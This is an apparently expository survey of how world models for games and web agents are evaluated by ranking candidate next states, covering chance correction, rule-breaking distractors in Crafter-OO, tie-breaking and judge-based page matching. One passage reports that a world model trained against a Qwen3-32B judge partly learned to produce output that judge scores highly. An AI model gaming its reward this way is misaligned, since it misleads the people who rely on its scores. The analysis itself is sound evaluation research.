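Correcting for chance gives random guessing the same score for every N, but the score of a model that does better than chance still depends on N. The model that could predict only the positions of the fixed objects scored 92% with 100 candidates and 6% with 10,000, and the corrected scores are 0.92 and 0.06. Its corrected average rank is 0.998 in both cases, because the model cannot distinguish the true state from one in 600 of the other candidates, however many there are. But the average rank gives no special weight to the top of the list.

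### One prediction, four candidate sets

Suppose a language model predicts what happens when the player gives water to the potato seed. These are the most probable lines among all those the game could print, with invented probabilities:

| Line | Probability |
|---|---|
| The objects transform into the pea | 0.060 |
| You are standing on the water | 0.050 |
| The objects transform into the carrot | 0.045 |
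| You are standing on the potato seed | 0.032 |
| The objects transform into the cow | 0.030 |
| The objects transform into the beet | 0.024 |
| The objects transform into the potato (true) | 0.020 |
| Any other line | less than 0.020 |

Now we rank the true line in four candidate sets without changing the prediction.

The first set adds six random lines from other rooms, about giraffes, elephants and other things absent from this room. The second is the list of seven valid next states. The third contains near-copies of the true line, ending in "pea", "carrot", "cow", "beet", "rhinoceros" and "elephant" instead of "potato". The fourth contains every text of the right form. If the game has 30 object names, there are 30 lines for standing on something, 30 for holding one object, 900 for holding two and 30 for transformations, or 990 in total.

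| Candidate set | N | Rank of the true line | Top-3 result | Chance level of top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | 7 | 1 | Success | 43% |
| Valid next states | 7 | 3 | Success | 43% |
| Near-copies of the truth | 7 | 5 | Failure | 43% |
| All texts of the right form | 990 | 7 | Failure | 0.3% |

The first three sets have the same N and therefore the same chance level, but the true line ranks first, third and fifth. The chance correction can't account for this, because the sets differ only in how hard the distractors are. The model can rank the true line first among the random states just by using what is in the room. To do so among the near-copies, it has to predict what a potato seed grows into, and it gives a pea three times the probability of the correct answer.

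In the fourth set, the true line ranks 7th but beats more than 99% of its competitors. Among the near-copies it ranks 5th, which is worse than a random guess would do on average. A model with these results on every transition would have a corrected top-3 accuracy of 1, 1, −0.75 or about 0, depending only on which set the experimenter used.

Random states are the least predictable choice of candidates in a game this small. Walking lines are so common that a random draw could easily include "You are standing on the water", which the model would rank above the true line. The draw could also include a second copy of the true line, which the experimenter would have to remove.

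### What to report about the candidates

A report should give N for every transition, or at least its distribution, so that readers can correct the score for chance without access to the model. N is easy to leave out because the usual definitions of top-k accuracy and MRR, such as those in *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, use only the rank. The chance level is 1 for any transition with fewer than k candidates.

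Reporting accuracy at several values of k also helps. Among all 1,000 states in the earlier example, model A is more accurate for every k up to 10, and model B is more accurate for k from 11 to 500. A single value of k would not show this. Once a program has ranked all the candidates, computing accuracy at other values of k takes almost no extra computation.

Researchers should publish the lists of candidates as well as describe how they were drawn. The description "random states from the store" fits both of Biza and colleagues' Atari datasets, yet C-SWM's scores on them differ by up to 82 percentage points. With the lists, other researchers can test a new model on the same distractors or check whether those distractors were too easy.

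Two useful baselines for interpreting a score are a random ranking of the same candidates and a ranking based on the true outcomes instead of the predicted ones. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports both for a model on Push-T, a block-pushing task where the candidates are actions. The model picked the best action 2.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a random ranking. Replacing the predicted observations with those the actions actually led to raised the model's rate to 20.7%, so the prediction step was losing information that the ranking needed. *MA-WAM* (2026), which tests a world model for several agents, also compares the model's choice with a random one from the same candidates.

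The other baseline copies the current state. For a model like C-SWM, this means using the encoded current image as the prediction. For text, the experimenter can rank the candidates by how many of their words appear in the description of the current state. If this ranks the true next state about as high as the language model does, the test gives no evidence that the model has learned what actions do.

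## Candidates that break the rules: the OneLife test in a game with chance events

Random distractors are often easy to reject because they come from a different place or time. An experimenter can make harder ones by changing a real state in a way the rules do not allow. Khan and colleagues did this to test OneLife, a system that learns how a game works from a single playthrough.

The OneLife test uses Crafter-OO, its own version of the survival game Crafter, in which the player gathers wood and stone, crafts tools and fights zombies. Crafter-OO represents the whole world as structured text with well over a hundred entries, such as the player's health and the position of every cow. Creatures move partly at random, so the same action in the same situation can have many results.

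### Where the probabilities come from

A language model first explores the game, with instructions to discover as many of its mechanics as possible. It survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random play. A language model then writes short Python programs, called laws, to explain the changes in the recorded transitions. Each law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for the new values of a few attributes. For example, one law adds one stone to the inventory when the player tries to mine stone while carrying a pickaxe.

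Several laws can apply to the same attribute. OneLife combines them by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of a weight:

P(attribute = v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …

Here φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i assigns to value v, and θᵢ is the law's weight. The probability of a whole next state is the product of its attributes' probabilities. OneLife chooses the weights that maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, which pushes the weights of wrong laws towards zero.

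The language model writes OneLife's laws, but the weighted laws supply the probabilities, so the scores don't measure the language model's own predictions. The ranking test would still work on a language model, because it only needs a function that returns the log-probability of a given next state. Rule-breaking is also a concern for language models. The prompt in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), which has a language model predict transitions in Minecraft, includes a reminder that the player can't move items into the slot where crafted items appear.

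### Eight ways to break the rules

A mutator is a small program that turns a state into one that the rules forbid. Khan and colleagues wrote eight of them:

| What the mutator does | When the result is illegal |
|---|---|
| Moves the player when the action was not a move | After this action |
| Adds a different item from the one the player was crafting | After this action |
| Adds the wrong resource when the player collects something | After this action |
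| Places the wrong object | After this action |
| Moves creatures to distant places | After any action |
| Gives creatures a random, incorrect health | After any action |
| Raises or lowers the player's health slightly | After any action, in most situations |
| Randomises everything in the inventory | After any action |

For instance, if the player sleeps, the first mutator moves them one square in a random direction. If they make a wooden pickaxe, the second mutator may give them a stone sword.

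In Playground-Text, every distractor was a state that another action could have produced, so a model had to predict the effect of the action actually taken. Here, half of the mutators produce states that a model can rule out without using the action. Suppose the player crafts a pickaxe and each applicable mutator supplies one distractor. The first two and last four mutators in the table apply, so there are seven candidates, including the true next state. A model that captures the game's rules but ignores the action can rule out four distractors, leaving at most three candidates. It would score at least 33% on top-1 accuracy by choosing among them at random, and 100% on top-3. If all the candidates were valid next states, the same model would do no better than chance.

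Conversely, a model might correctly predict what each action does but also predict that cows sometimes jump across the map. Ranking only valid next states would never reveal this error, because no candidate contains such a jump.

Khan and colleagues report 7 to 11 candidates per transition, but their published procedure uses each mutator at most once, so it can't produce more than nine. They may have used some mutators several times with different random choices.

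### Whether the distractor starts from the old state or the new one

In the paper's main text, mutators alter the true next state, but in the appendix code they alter a copy of the current state. The conference version by Khan and colleagues keeps both descriptions. Which state the mutators alter can change the ranking when other things move during the same step.

Suppose a model expects a nearby cow to stay put with probability 0.60 and to move in each of four directions with probability 0.10. It also gives a probability of 0.15 to an illegal drop in the player's health. The cow moves left and the player's health stays the same. (The numbers are invented.)

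| Candidate | Cow | Health | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next state | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| True next state with lower health | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Current state with lower health | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The distractor made from the current state scores higher than the true next state because it leaves the cow where the model predicts it will be. A model with perfectly accurate rules would give the drop in health zero probability and avoid the mistake. But a language model would have the current state in its prompt, and copying most of it would favour this kind of distractor.

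### Results for five models

The Random World Model gives every candidate the same probability. WorldCoder uses a language model to write one program for the whole game and assumes the game has no chance events. The other three use OneLife's laws but set the weights differently. One sets them with the method from PoE-World, an earlier system that also multiplies the predictions of small programs, and one leaves them unfitted.

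| Model | Top-1 accuracy | MRR | Edit distance | Edit distance as a share of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.764 | 0.058 |
| OneLife's laws, no inference | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.540 | 0.057 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World inference | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.634 | 0.071 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.180 | 0.181 |
| Random World Model | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.538 | 0.809 |

These are averages over ten trials. Each scenario, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie, counts equally however many transitions it has.

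The random model's top-1 accuracy of 8.5% is lower than guessing should produce. A random guess is right 14.3% of the time with 7 candidates and 9.1% of the time with 11, so no mixture of those sizes can give an expected accuracy below 9.1%. The model's MRR of 0.322 suggests that the sets averaged between eight and nine candidates, which would put expected top-1 accuracy between 11% and 12%. The shortfall could be due to chance if the ten trials contained only a few hundred guesses in total.

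By that standard, PoE-World's 10.8% is no better than guessing. OneLife's 18.7% is better, but an illegal state still came first about four times in five. Khan and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that their model accurately understands the game's laws and gives invalid transitions low probability. The MRR does show that the true state was often close to the top. When it did not come first, its average reciprocal rank was about 0.36, between the values for second and third place.

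Fitting the weights raised top-1 accuracy from 13.0% to 18.7%, even though it only maximised likelihood. In WorldLLM, selecting hypotheses for likelihood improved the ranking much less reliably. One difference is that OneLife's laws assign probabilities to attribute values, so there is no writing style to learn, and a gain in likelihood has to come from better predictions about the state.

### What the edit distance adds

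To calculate the edit distance, a program draws one next state from the model and counts the changes needed to turn it into the true next state. If the model moves the player correctly but wrongly lowers their health from 9 to 8, the distance is 1. The last column shows this count divided by the number of elements in the state.

The two kinds of score favor different models. The version without inference needs 0.224 fewer edits than the full one, but the full one has higher top-1 accuracy and MRR. The difference in edits is tiny, and Khan and colleagues give no measure of variation between trials, so it is best to treat it as a tie. The scores diverge more clearly for PoE-World, which needs less than a tenth as many edits as the random model but has nearly the same top-1 accuracy.

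Most of a state stays the same from one step to the next, and the random model does badly partly because it changes things that should stay the same. A copy of the current state would avoid all those errors. Khan and colleagues do not report the edit distance for such a copy, so it is hard to tell how much of a score like 8.764 reflects successful prediction.

### MRR does depend on the number of candidates

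Increasing the number of candidates from 7 to 11 lowers the chance level of MRR by almost 0.1, which is about three-quarters of OneLife's lead over PoE-World inference.

The ranking of the five models is probably reliable, since they were all tested on candidate sets of similar sizes. Comparing scenarios is a problem, though, because the number of candidates depends on which mutators apply. Khan and colleagues also report MRR for 23 separate scenarios, and a model that guesses throughout would appear to understand those with small sets better than those with large ones.

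Applying the chance correction from the previous section to each transition fixes this. With the random model's MRR of 0.322 as the chance level for the whole test, OneLife's corrected MRR is 0.23 and PoE-World's is 0.04.

### Ties and models that make a single prediction

A deterministic program like WorldCoder's predicts one next state, in effect giving it probability 1 and every other state 0. If any of the hundred-odd entries in its prediction is wrong, the true next state gets 0. The distractors almost always get 0 as well, so all the candidates tie. A product of laws can have the same problem, because one law that gives the true value zero probability makes the whole product zero.

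The score then depends entirely on the rule for ties:

| Place of the true state when all candidates tie | Top-1 accuracy | MRR, 7 candidates | MRR, 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random | 14.3% or 9.1% | 0.370 | 0.275 |
| Middle | 0% | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Last | 0% | 0.143 | 0.091 |

Tie-breaking has distorted published results in link prediction. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that the model CapsE gave an average of 197 wrong answers the same score as the right one. Its MRR was 0.511 when the right answer was placed first among the tied answers (as in the original evaluation), 0.150 when ties were ordered randomly, and 0.134 when the right answer was placed last.

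Sun and colleagues recommend a random order. *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning* (2018) instead uses the middle place, the convention suggested earlier. That works well for the average rank, but the table shows that it gives a guessing model less than chance on both top-1 accuracy and MRR. For these scores it is fairer to average over every possible order of the tied candidates. If b candidates rank above the tied group and the group has g members, including the true state, then

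expected top-k success = (k − b) / g

with negative values counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The expected reciprocal rank is the average of 1/(b + 1), 1/(b + 2), …, 1/(b + g).

Khan and colleagues don't discuss ties, but their code puts tied candidates in random order. It shuffles the candidates and then sorts them with Python's standard function, which keeps tied items in their existing order.

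This makes WorldCoder's 0.0% surprising, because if all its candidates had tied, it would have scored about as well as the random model. Its MRR of 0.264 doesn't fit any row of the table. At least one distractor must have ranked above the true state almost every time. Perhaps the program predicted that the creatures would stay still and the test gave partial credit for near matches, which would favour distractors made from the current state. This is a guess, because Khan and colleagues don't explain how they got log-probabilities from WorldCoder.

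### What chance events do to top-k accuracy

Suppose an action can lead to m equally likely next states, all of which are in the candidate set. Any k candidates include the true next state with probability at most k/m, so no model can have a higher expected top-k accuracy, even if it assigns every outcome the correct probability. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the limit is the total probability of the k most likely ones.

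In an example from Khan and colleagues, a zombie has a 60% chance of moving up, 20% of moving left, 10% of staying, and 5% each of moving right or down. If those are the true probabilities and the candidates are the five outcomes, the highest possible accuracy is 60% for top-1 and 90% for top-3. This limit drops quickly with several creatures. Three cows that each have five equally likely moves can produce 125 different next states, so top-3 accuracy can't exceed 2.4%.

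As in the earlier example with the water and the potato seed, an overconfident model can do just as well as a calibrated one. When m outcomes are equally likely, a calibrated model gives them all the same probability, so its score depends on how ties are broken. If ties are broken at random, its expected top-k accuracy is k/m, the same as that of an overconfident model that ranks the outcomes arbitrarily. If the true state is placed last among the tied outcomes, the calibrated model scores zero unless k is at least m.

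An overconfident model can score better on edit distance than a calibrated one. A calibrated model samples the zombie's move from the true probabilities, so its prediction matches the real move 41.5% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). A model that always predicts "up" is right 60% of the time.

A single written prediction also doesn't show how much probability the model assigns to the alternatives. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a language model reasons about several replies that a user might give, then writes down just one. Scoring each possible reply would show these probabilities, but the experimenter would have to do so before the model's reasoning settles on one.

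Khan and colleagues mostly avoid the k/m limit because their candidate sets are meant to contain only one legal outcome. A perfect model gives all the other candidates zero probability and ranks the true state first every time, however unlikely it was. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022) explains a similar problem in link prediction, where top-k accuracy marks some correct answers wrong if a question has more than k of them. Researchers therefore often remove the other known correct answers from the ranking. In an example from *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020), the model has to name a Tim Burton film and the expected answer is *Edward Scissorhands*. Ranking *Alice in Wonderland*, also a Burton film, above it does not lower the model's score.

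However, this means the test no longer checks the probabilities of chance events. A model that assigned equal probability to the zombie moving in each direction could still get a perfect score.

Some of the distractors may also be legal. The mutator for creatures' health avoids values close to the current one because such changes could occur naturally. The mutator for the player's health is not described as taking this precaution, and a player standing next to a zombie may well lose a little health. A good model could then rank the "illegal" state first and lose a point.

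Crafter-OO's transition function takes the state of the random-number generator as an input. An experimenter can therefore repeat the same action thousands of times with different random numbers to see which next states are possible and roughly how likely each one is. GitHub user codezakh published the code as *crafter_oo*.

### Choosing between two plans

Khan and colleagues also tested whether OneLife could choose the better of two plans. They wrote both plans as programs, ran each one ten times in the real game and in the model, and compared the rewards.

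| Scenario | Plans compared | Rewards in the game | Rewards in OneLife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie Fighter | Make a sword first, or fight immediately | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.03 and 1.67 |
| Stone Miner | Make a pickaxe first, or mine immediately | 3.0 and 0.0 | 3.0 and 0.0 |
| Sword Maker | Reuse one crafting table, or build one per sword | 4.0 and 2.0 | 4.0 and 2.0 |

The reward is damage per second in the first scenario, stone collected in the second and swords made in the third. OneLife ranked the right plan higher in all three, and some plans took more than 30 steps. This is good evidence that it had learned a few important rules, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe.

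The planning check is weaker evidence for the ranking score. Choosing at random between two plans in each of the three scenarios would get all three right one time in eight. In Zombie Fighter, the scenario that depends most on chance, OneLife overestimated the reward for fighting immediately by two-thirds, so it would have had more trouble choosing between two plans of similar quality. Khan and colleagues also ran the check only on OneLife. If the version without inference, or even the one with PoE-World's weights, had chosen the same plans, the differences in top-1 accuracy and MRR would not have affected the decision.

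## Candidates from other actions: next-state tests for web agents

The potato room has seven valid next states, but a web page has far too many to list, because an agent can type any text into a search box or go to any address. Chae and colleagues faced this problem on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website. Their trained world model raised an agent's success rate from 11.6% to 22.3% on map tasks, but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on the shopping site. They suggest that searches there return too many different lists of products for the model to learn.

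Trying each action and recording the result, as an experimenter can in a game, is slow on a website because the program has to repeat every action that led to an earlier page to get back to it. A search agent that explored this way took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for Chae and colleagues' agent, which only predicted the pages. The models usually read a page as an accessibility tree, a text outline that numbers each link and button. Those numbers can change when the browser reloads the page, so even a single page has no fixed text.

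Researchers therefore make do with two pages that someone has actually visited, the true next page and one distractor. Guessing scores 50%.

### A distractor from the same trajectory

Chae and colleagues recorded people doing WebArena tasks. Each attempt at a task gave a trajectory, which is a sequence of pages and actions, and they took 100 steps from these trajectories. For each step, a program searched the same trajectory for the page whose text was most similar to the true next page.

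In their published example, the current page describes a fruit tea and the action is a click on "Add to Wish List". Both candidates are wish-list pages with the same menus, and they differ most visibly in their element numbers, which may reveal the answer. The numbers on the current page go up to at least 19601, and one candidate starts at 19748 and the other at 17045. If the browser numbers elements in the order it creates them, the candidate that starts at 19748 is more likely to come next.

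Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75% accuracy, much lower than people. Claude did little better than guessing. Chae and colleagues concluded that current language models have no world model of the web.

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) reused the test with 100 new steps from WebArena and got very different results. They also grouped the pairs by how similar the two pages were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

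| Accuracy | Similarity below 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 or more | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 61.1% | 84.8% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.2% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 81.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.9% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% |

The first two models did worst on the least similar pairs, which should be the easiest, but this could easily be luck. The percentages fit group sizes of 18, 33 and 49, so Qwen's 61.1% is 11 correct answers out of 18, with a standard error of about 11 points.

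Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% here and about 50% in the original test, a difference too large to be due to chance. Mei and colleagues left out steps near the start and end of each trajectory, used failed attempts as well as successful ones, and had the model explain its reasoning before answering. It is unclear which of these changes, if any, affected the score. Until that is known, we can't conclude much about language models in general from either result.

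### The models chose between pages they could read

Mei and colleagues' formula defines the model's answer as the candidate with the higher probability given the current page and the action. In their prompt, however, they show the model both candidates and ask it to reason about the next state and reply with A or B. Chae and colleagues also prompted their models to choose a candidate.

The 86% is therefore a different measure from the top-1 accuracy used for Playground-Text, where the program compared the probabilities of the candidate texts. A model that can read both pages can work backwards from them, for example by noticing a confirmation message and connecting it to the button in the action. A world model that helps an agent plan isn't given these pages, so it has to predict the message itself.

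Asking the model to choose among candidate pages works even when the model's owner doesn't reveal token probabilities. It also avoids scoring whole pages token by token, where differences in length and unpredictable element numbers would distort the comparison. But the experimenter learns only which page the model picked, not how strongly it preferred that page to the others.

### What happened over longer horizons

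Mei and colleagues also had the models write complete plans for 40 tasks, and a language model checked each plan against the software's tutorials. Only 50% to 65% of the plans agreed with the tutorials, but 85% to 95% did when the models could read a relevant tutorial first.

They attribute the low scores to a failure to look far ahead. But the drop from 86% to 65% is hard to interpret because one test is a choice between two pages and the other requires a whole plan with the right button names in the right order. The improvement with tutorials suggests that the models often didn't know where things were on a particular site.

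Mei and colleagues' experiments with agents are better evidence. They varied how many steps the world model imagined before the agent acted. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu et al., 2025) introduced WebDreamer, an agent that imagines the outcomes of its actions without tutorials. In Mei and colleagues' tests, WebDreamer's success rate levelled off and then fell when it imagined more than two steps. R-WoM, which gives the world model tutorials, kept improving up to about three steps. One would expect this if each imagined page adds errors to the next.

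### Pages that other actions reached

The distractors in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* are much closer to the valid next states of Playground-Text. They come from Go-Browse, an existing collection of trajectories in WebArena. Different trajectories often include the same page followed by different actions. The researchers merged the repeated pages to form a graph, in which each page is a point and each action is an arrow to the page that followed. A page with several outgoing arrows is a branching point.

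They found 7,730 branching points in 2,839 trajectories and made four pairs from each, for a total of 30,920. Each pair contains the page that followed a given action and a page that followed a different action from the same starting page.

Suppose an agent is looking at its to-do list on GitLab, a site for software projects, and clicks a link to a project's files. A distractor from elsewhere in the trajectory might be a settings page three clicks away. A model can reject it without knowing what the click does, because nothing on the to-do list leads there. If the distractor is the page that another link on the to-do list opens, both candidates are one click away, and the model can only determine which one comes next from the action.

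As in Playground-Text, a model that ignores the action scores at chance on such pairs if each page is the true one equally often. It may score above chance when the distractors come from the same trajectory. When an action only opens a small menu, for example, the page most similar to the true next page may be the current page, and neither team's description of the test excludes the current page as a distractor. A model could then choose correctly just by predicting that the page will change.

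However, pages from the same trajectory can also be very hard to tell apart, as the two wish lists show, and pages behind different links can be easy to tell apart. If one link leads to files and the other to a calendar, the link names are nearly enough to identify the right page. The branching data also contain only the actions that some agent took, so they are a small sample of the valid next pages.

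### A judge that sees neither the page nor the action

In the test built on these pairs, called predicted-state matching, the world model doesn't see the candidates:

1. The world model receives the task, the earlier actions, the current page and the new action, and writes a prediction of the next page in any form it likes.
2. A second language model, the judge, receives the prediction and the two candidate pages in random order. It does not see the task, the current page or the action.
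3. The judge picks the page that better fits the prediction, and the prediction counts as correct if this is the true next page.

This test is harder for the world model than choosing between two visible pages, because the model's prediction has to contain whatever distinguishes them. Unlike exact match, the test also accepts any wording.

The researchers used the same procedure to train a world model from Qwen3-8B. For each training example, the model wrote eight predictions, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that led the judge to pick the right page, with a smaller reward for using the required format.

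These are the results on pairs held out from training. The main judge, Qwen3-32B, is also the one that supplied the rewards.

| World model | Qwen3-32B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Llama-3.1-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by matching | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| WebDreamer-7B | 74.5% | 76.9% | 76.1% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 62.9% | – | – |
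| GPT-4o | 49.4% | – | – |
| Trained to write the full next page | 47.8% | – | – |

WebDreamer-7B writes a short summary of what changes, and WebWorld-8B writes an accessibility tree. The accuracies for the individual websites are consistent with a test set of 875 pairs, which gives the overall scores a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the judge guesses at random when a prediction is uninformative, and no prediction misleads it, an accuracy of 80.8% means that about 62% of the predictions identified the right page.

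GPT-4o's score is surprisingly low. Gu et al. found that their specialised world model, WebDreamer-7B, performed about as well as GPT-4o, but here it scores 25 points higher. Even the much smaller Qwen3-8B beats GPT-4o without any extra training, so the prompt may not have suited GPT-4o.

### The training objective and the form of the prediction

The last row of the table is the data-matched baseline. It also started from Qwen3-8B and used the same branching data, but it learned to reproduce the accessibility tree of the next page. It scored 15 points below the original Qwen3-8B.

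*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* attributes the gap between the two trained models to the training objective. But the models also differ in the form of their predictions, since one writes whole pages and the other writes descriptions of about 92 tokens. Form alone can affect results substantially. Chae and colleagues trained two versions of their own world model, both to imitate a given text. An agent completed 22.0% of 200 tasks with the version that described changes, and 14.5% with the version that wrote the full page. A baseline trained to imitate short descriptions of the changes in the branching data would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the form.

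WebWorld-8B also writes trees and scores 70.2%, so the form of the predictions doesn't fully explain the scores either. But WebWorld-8B was trained on more than a million trajectories, and its predictions average only 413 tokens. Chae and colleagues measured about 4,000 tokens for a typical page, so WebWorld's trees were probably incomplete.

### What the judge adds to the score

The model trained by matching was trained on the same task as the test, with the same judge, Qwen3-32B, so its lead there is expected. That lead over the next-best model shrinks from 6.3 points with Qwen3-32B to 4.4 with GPT-4o and 3.2 with Llama, so the model seems to have learned partly how to produce output that Qwen3-32B scores highly. The 80.8% is the best result from four versions with different weights on the format reward, though the others scored about 79%.

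The researchers kept the mix of websites similar in the training and test sets, but they don't mention keeping all the pairs from one branching point in the same set. If some points contributed pairs to both sets, the model was trained on some of the test pages.

Hiding the action from the judge is only partly effective, because the world model receives the action as input and can repeat it in its prediction. In the GitLab example, the trained model predicts that the page will show the project's files "as the 'Files' link was clicked". The judge can then work out which page a click on "Files" would open. In the extreme case, the world model would only copy the action and the judge would do all the predicting. An easy check would be to give the judge only the action and measure how often it picks the right page.

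The judge can also make mistakes when the prediction is correct. It has to compare a few sentences with two long outlines, and it may miss the one line that matters. To measure this, an experimenter could give it accurate descriptions of what changed. The judge's accuracy on those would be a more realistic maximum for the test than 100%.

Some pairs may have no right answer at all. Two clicks on plain text both leave the page as it was, so the true next page and the distractor are the same. If a share d of the pairs are indistinguishable, even a perfect world model with a perfect judge can expect only

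maximum accuracy = 1 − d/2

or 95% if a tenth of the pairs are like this. Removing identical pages is simple, but pages that differ only in a clock or an element number need more care. It would help to report accuracy by similarity, as Mei and colleagues did.

### Whether telling pages apart helps an agent choose

Showing a web agent the outcomes of possible actions helps it choose the right one. Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten possible actions at each step, only one of which was right. It picked that one 53% of the time when given only the actions, and 73% of the time when also given the real page that each action led to.

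Predicted pages are less reliable than real ones. The predicted-state matching study tests whether they still help a language model rank actions on WebPRMBench, where each item has one preferred action and four rejected ones. The ranker gets the world models' predictions as extra information in its prompt and has to put the preferred action first, which guessing would achieve 20% of the time.

| Preferred action ranked first | No predictions | WebWorld-8B's predictions | Predictions from the model trained by matching |
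|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, not trained as a ranker | 26.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained as a ranker | 42.8% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a ranker | 55.8% | 67.6% | 72.7% |

This is better evidence than the matching score, because the world model was never trained to rank actions. The order is the same in every row. When the two untrained rankers compared the preferred action with one rejected action at a time, WebWorld's predictions slightly lowered their accuracy, while predictions from the model trained by matching raised it.

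The advantage over WebWorld is uneven, though. With the trained ranker, it averages 5.1 points over four collections of tasks, but about four-fifths of that comes from Mind2Web, where the gap is 16 points. On WorkArena, WebWorld's predictions worked better by 2 points. A ranker can also be improved without predictions, by training it to reason about its choice. WebArbiter-7B, which was trained this way, scored 74.6%.

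The researchers also tested a complete agent on WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o choosing the actions. It completed 13.9% of the tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and picked the best, and 28.5% when it also saw a prediction for each of the five. These percentages are consistent with a set of 165 tasks, which would mean that adding predictions let the agent complete 11 more tasks. The gain of 6.7 points is promising but could be due to chance, since its standard error is nearly 5 points if the runs are treated as independent.

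The ranking comparison included only two world models, and the test of the complete agent included only one. Neither included WebDreamer-7B, which beat WebWorld-8B at matching with the main judge. The results are good evidence that predicted pages help an agent choose, but much weaker evidence that the matching score shows which world model will help most. Running the same agent with several world models and comparing its success rates with their matching scores would test the second claim directly.

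## What the constraint hides: free generation and longer sequences

A web agent's world model has to generate its prediction without a list of options. Having the model rank valid next states removes that difficulty, but also hides some of its mistakes.

Suppose a model gives the potato line a probability of 0.004 and each of the other six valid lines 0.001. The true line ranks first, so the model passes even a top-1 test, and a model with probabilities like these on every transition would score 100%. But the seven probabilities add up to only 0.01, so without the constraint, 99% of the model's predictions would be lines that the game could not print at that moment.

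How bad this is depends on what text gets the other 99% of the probability. If most of it goes to "The objects transform into the carrot", the model is wrong about potato seeds and the mask has hidden the error. But most of it may instead go to "The seed grows into a potato", which is correct and only worded differently from the valid state. The total probability of the valid states is the same in both cases, so an experimenter who finds a low total should also sample some text without the mask and read it.

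### When a working program can use the same mask

One reply to this objection is that a program using the world model can apply the same mask. GENRE, for example, outputs only the titles of existing Wikipedia articles, and its users have no reason to care what it would have written without the mask. The constrained score is the right one for such a system.

The reply holds if the program can list the valid next states while it runs. It can do this in Playground-Text, but then it hardly needs a language model. If it builds the list by trying every legal action, it has already computed what happens when the player waters the seed. The mask is more useful where the rules determine what is possible but not what will happen. For example, a chess program can list every legal response to a move and use the world model to predict which one a particular opponent will choose.

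For a web page, a terminal or a conversation, a program can enforce at most the form of the output, so a well-formed page can still show the wrong price. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues describe simulators restricted to writing HTML that a browser can display, and report that these stay more stable than open-ended ones when agents train in them.

Another option is to discard predictions that look unreliable. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show an agent a prediction only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is high enough. They had found that noisy predictions led the agent to worse choices than no predictions. This score is normalised by length, so the filter has the same bias towards long, predictable texts.

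Building the mask also requires the current state. A model that predicts several steps ahead has to build the list of valid states for the second step from its first prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the true state may not be on the list.

### GPT-4 without a list

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the next state of text games about science and everyday tasks. Each state was a structured list of objects and their properties, and they scored GPT-4's predictions by exact match. Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, has 76,369 transitions from 31 games. They tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of these transitions, the same number that RLVR-World later used.

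They separated changes caused by the action from changes caused by the environment. If the player turns on a sink, the action changes the sink from off to on. The environment then fills the cup standing in it. These are GPT-4's scores on transitions in which something changed:

| Rules in the prompt | Form of the prediction | Changes by the action | Changes by the environment | Whole transition |
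|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | Full state | 77.1% | 38.6% | 59.9% |
| Written by a person | Changes only | 68.4% | 22.2% | 51.6% |
| Written by a language model | Full state | 76.1% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Written by a language model | Changes only | 75.2% | 49.7% | 59.5% |
| None | Full state | 70.8% | 24.4% | 54.1% |
| None | Changes only | 67.7% | 22.3% | 52.2% |

The whole-transition scores are higher than those for the environment, probably because in many transitions only the action changes anything.

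Restricting GPT-4 to a list of valid next states would have hidden many of the environment errors. Once the sink is on, the game fills the cup whatever the player does next, so every state on the list has water in the cup and GPT-4 could not leave it empty. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often wrongly left a property unchanged when it had to predict the effects of the player's action and the game's own changes at once.

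Four of the researchers also tried the task and averaged 80%, against 49% for GPT-4. They used the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst, and picked transitions so that GPT-4 would fail about half of them. The comparison shows that people can do the task, but it exaggerates their lead.

### Examples and training

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on five environments, again by exact match. They include ALFWorld, a game of household tasks; TextWorld, which generates text adventures; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and StableToolBench, which imitates the responses of software tools.

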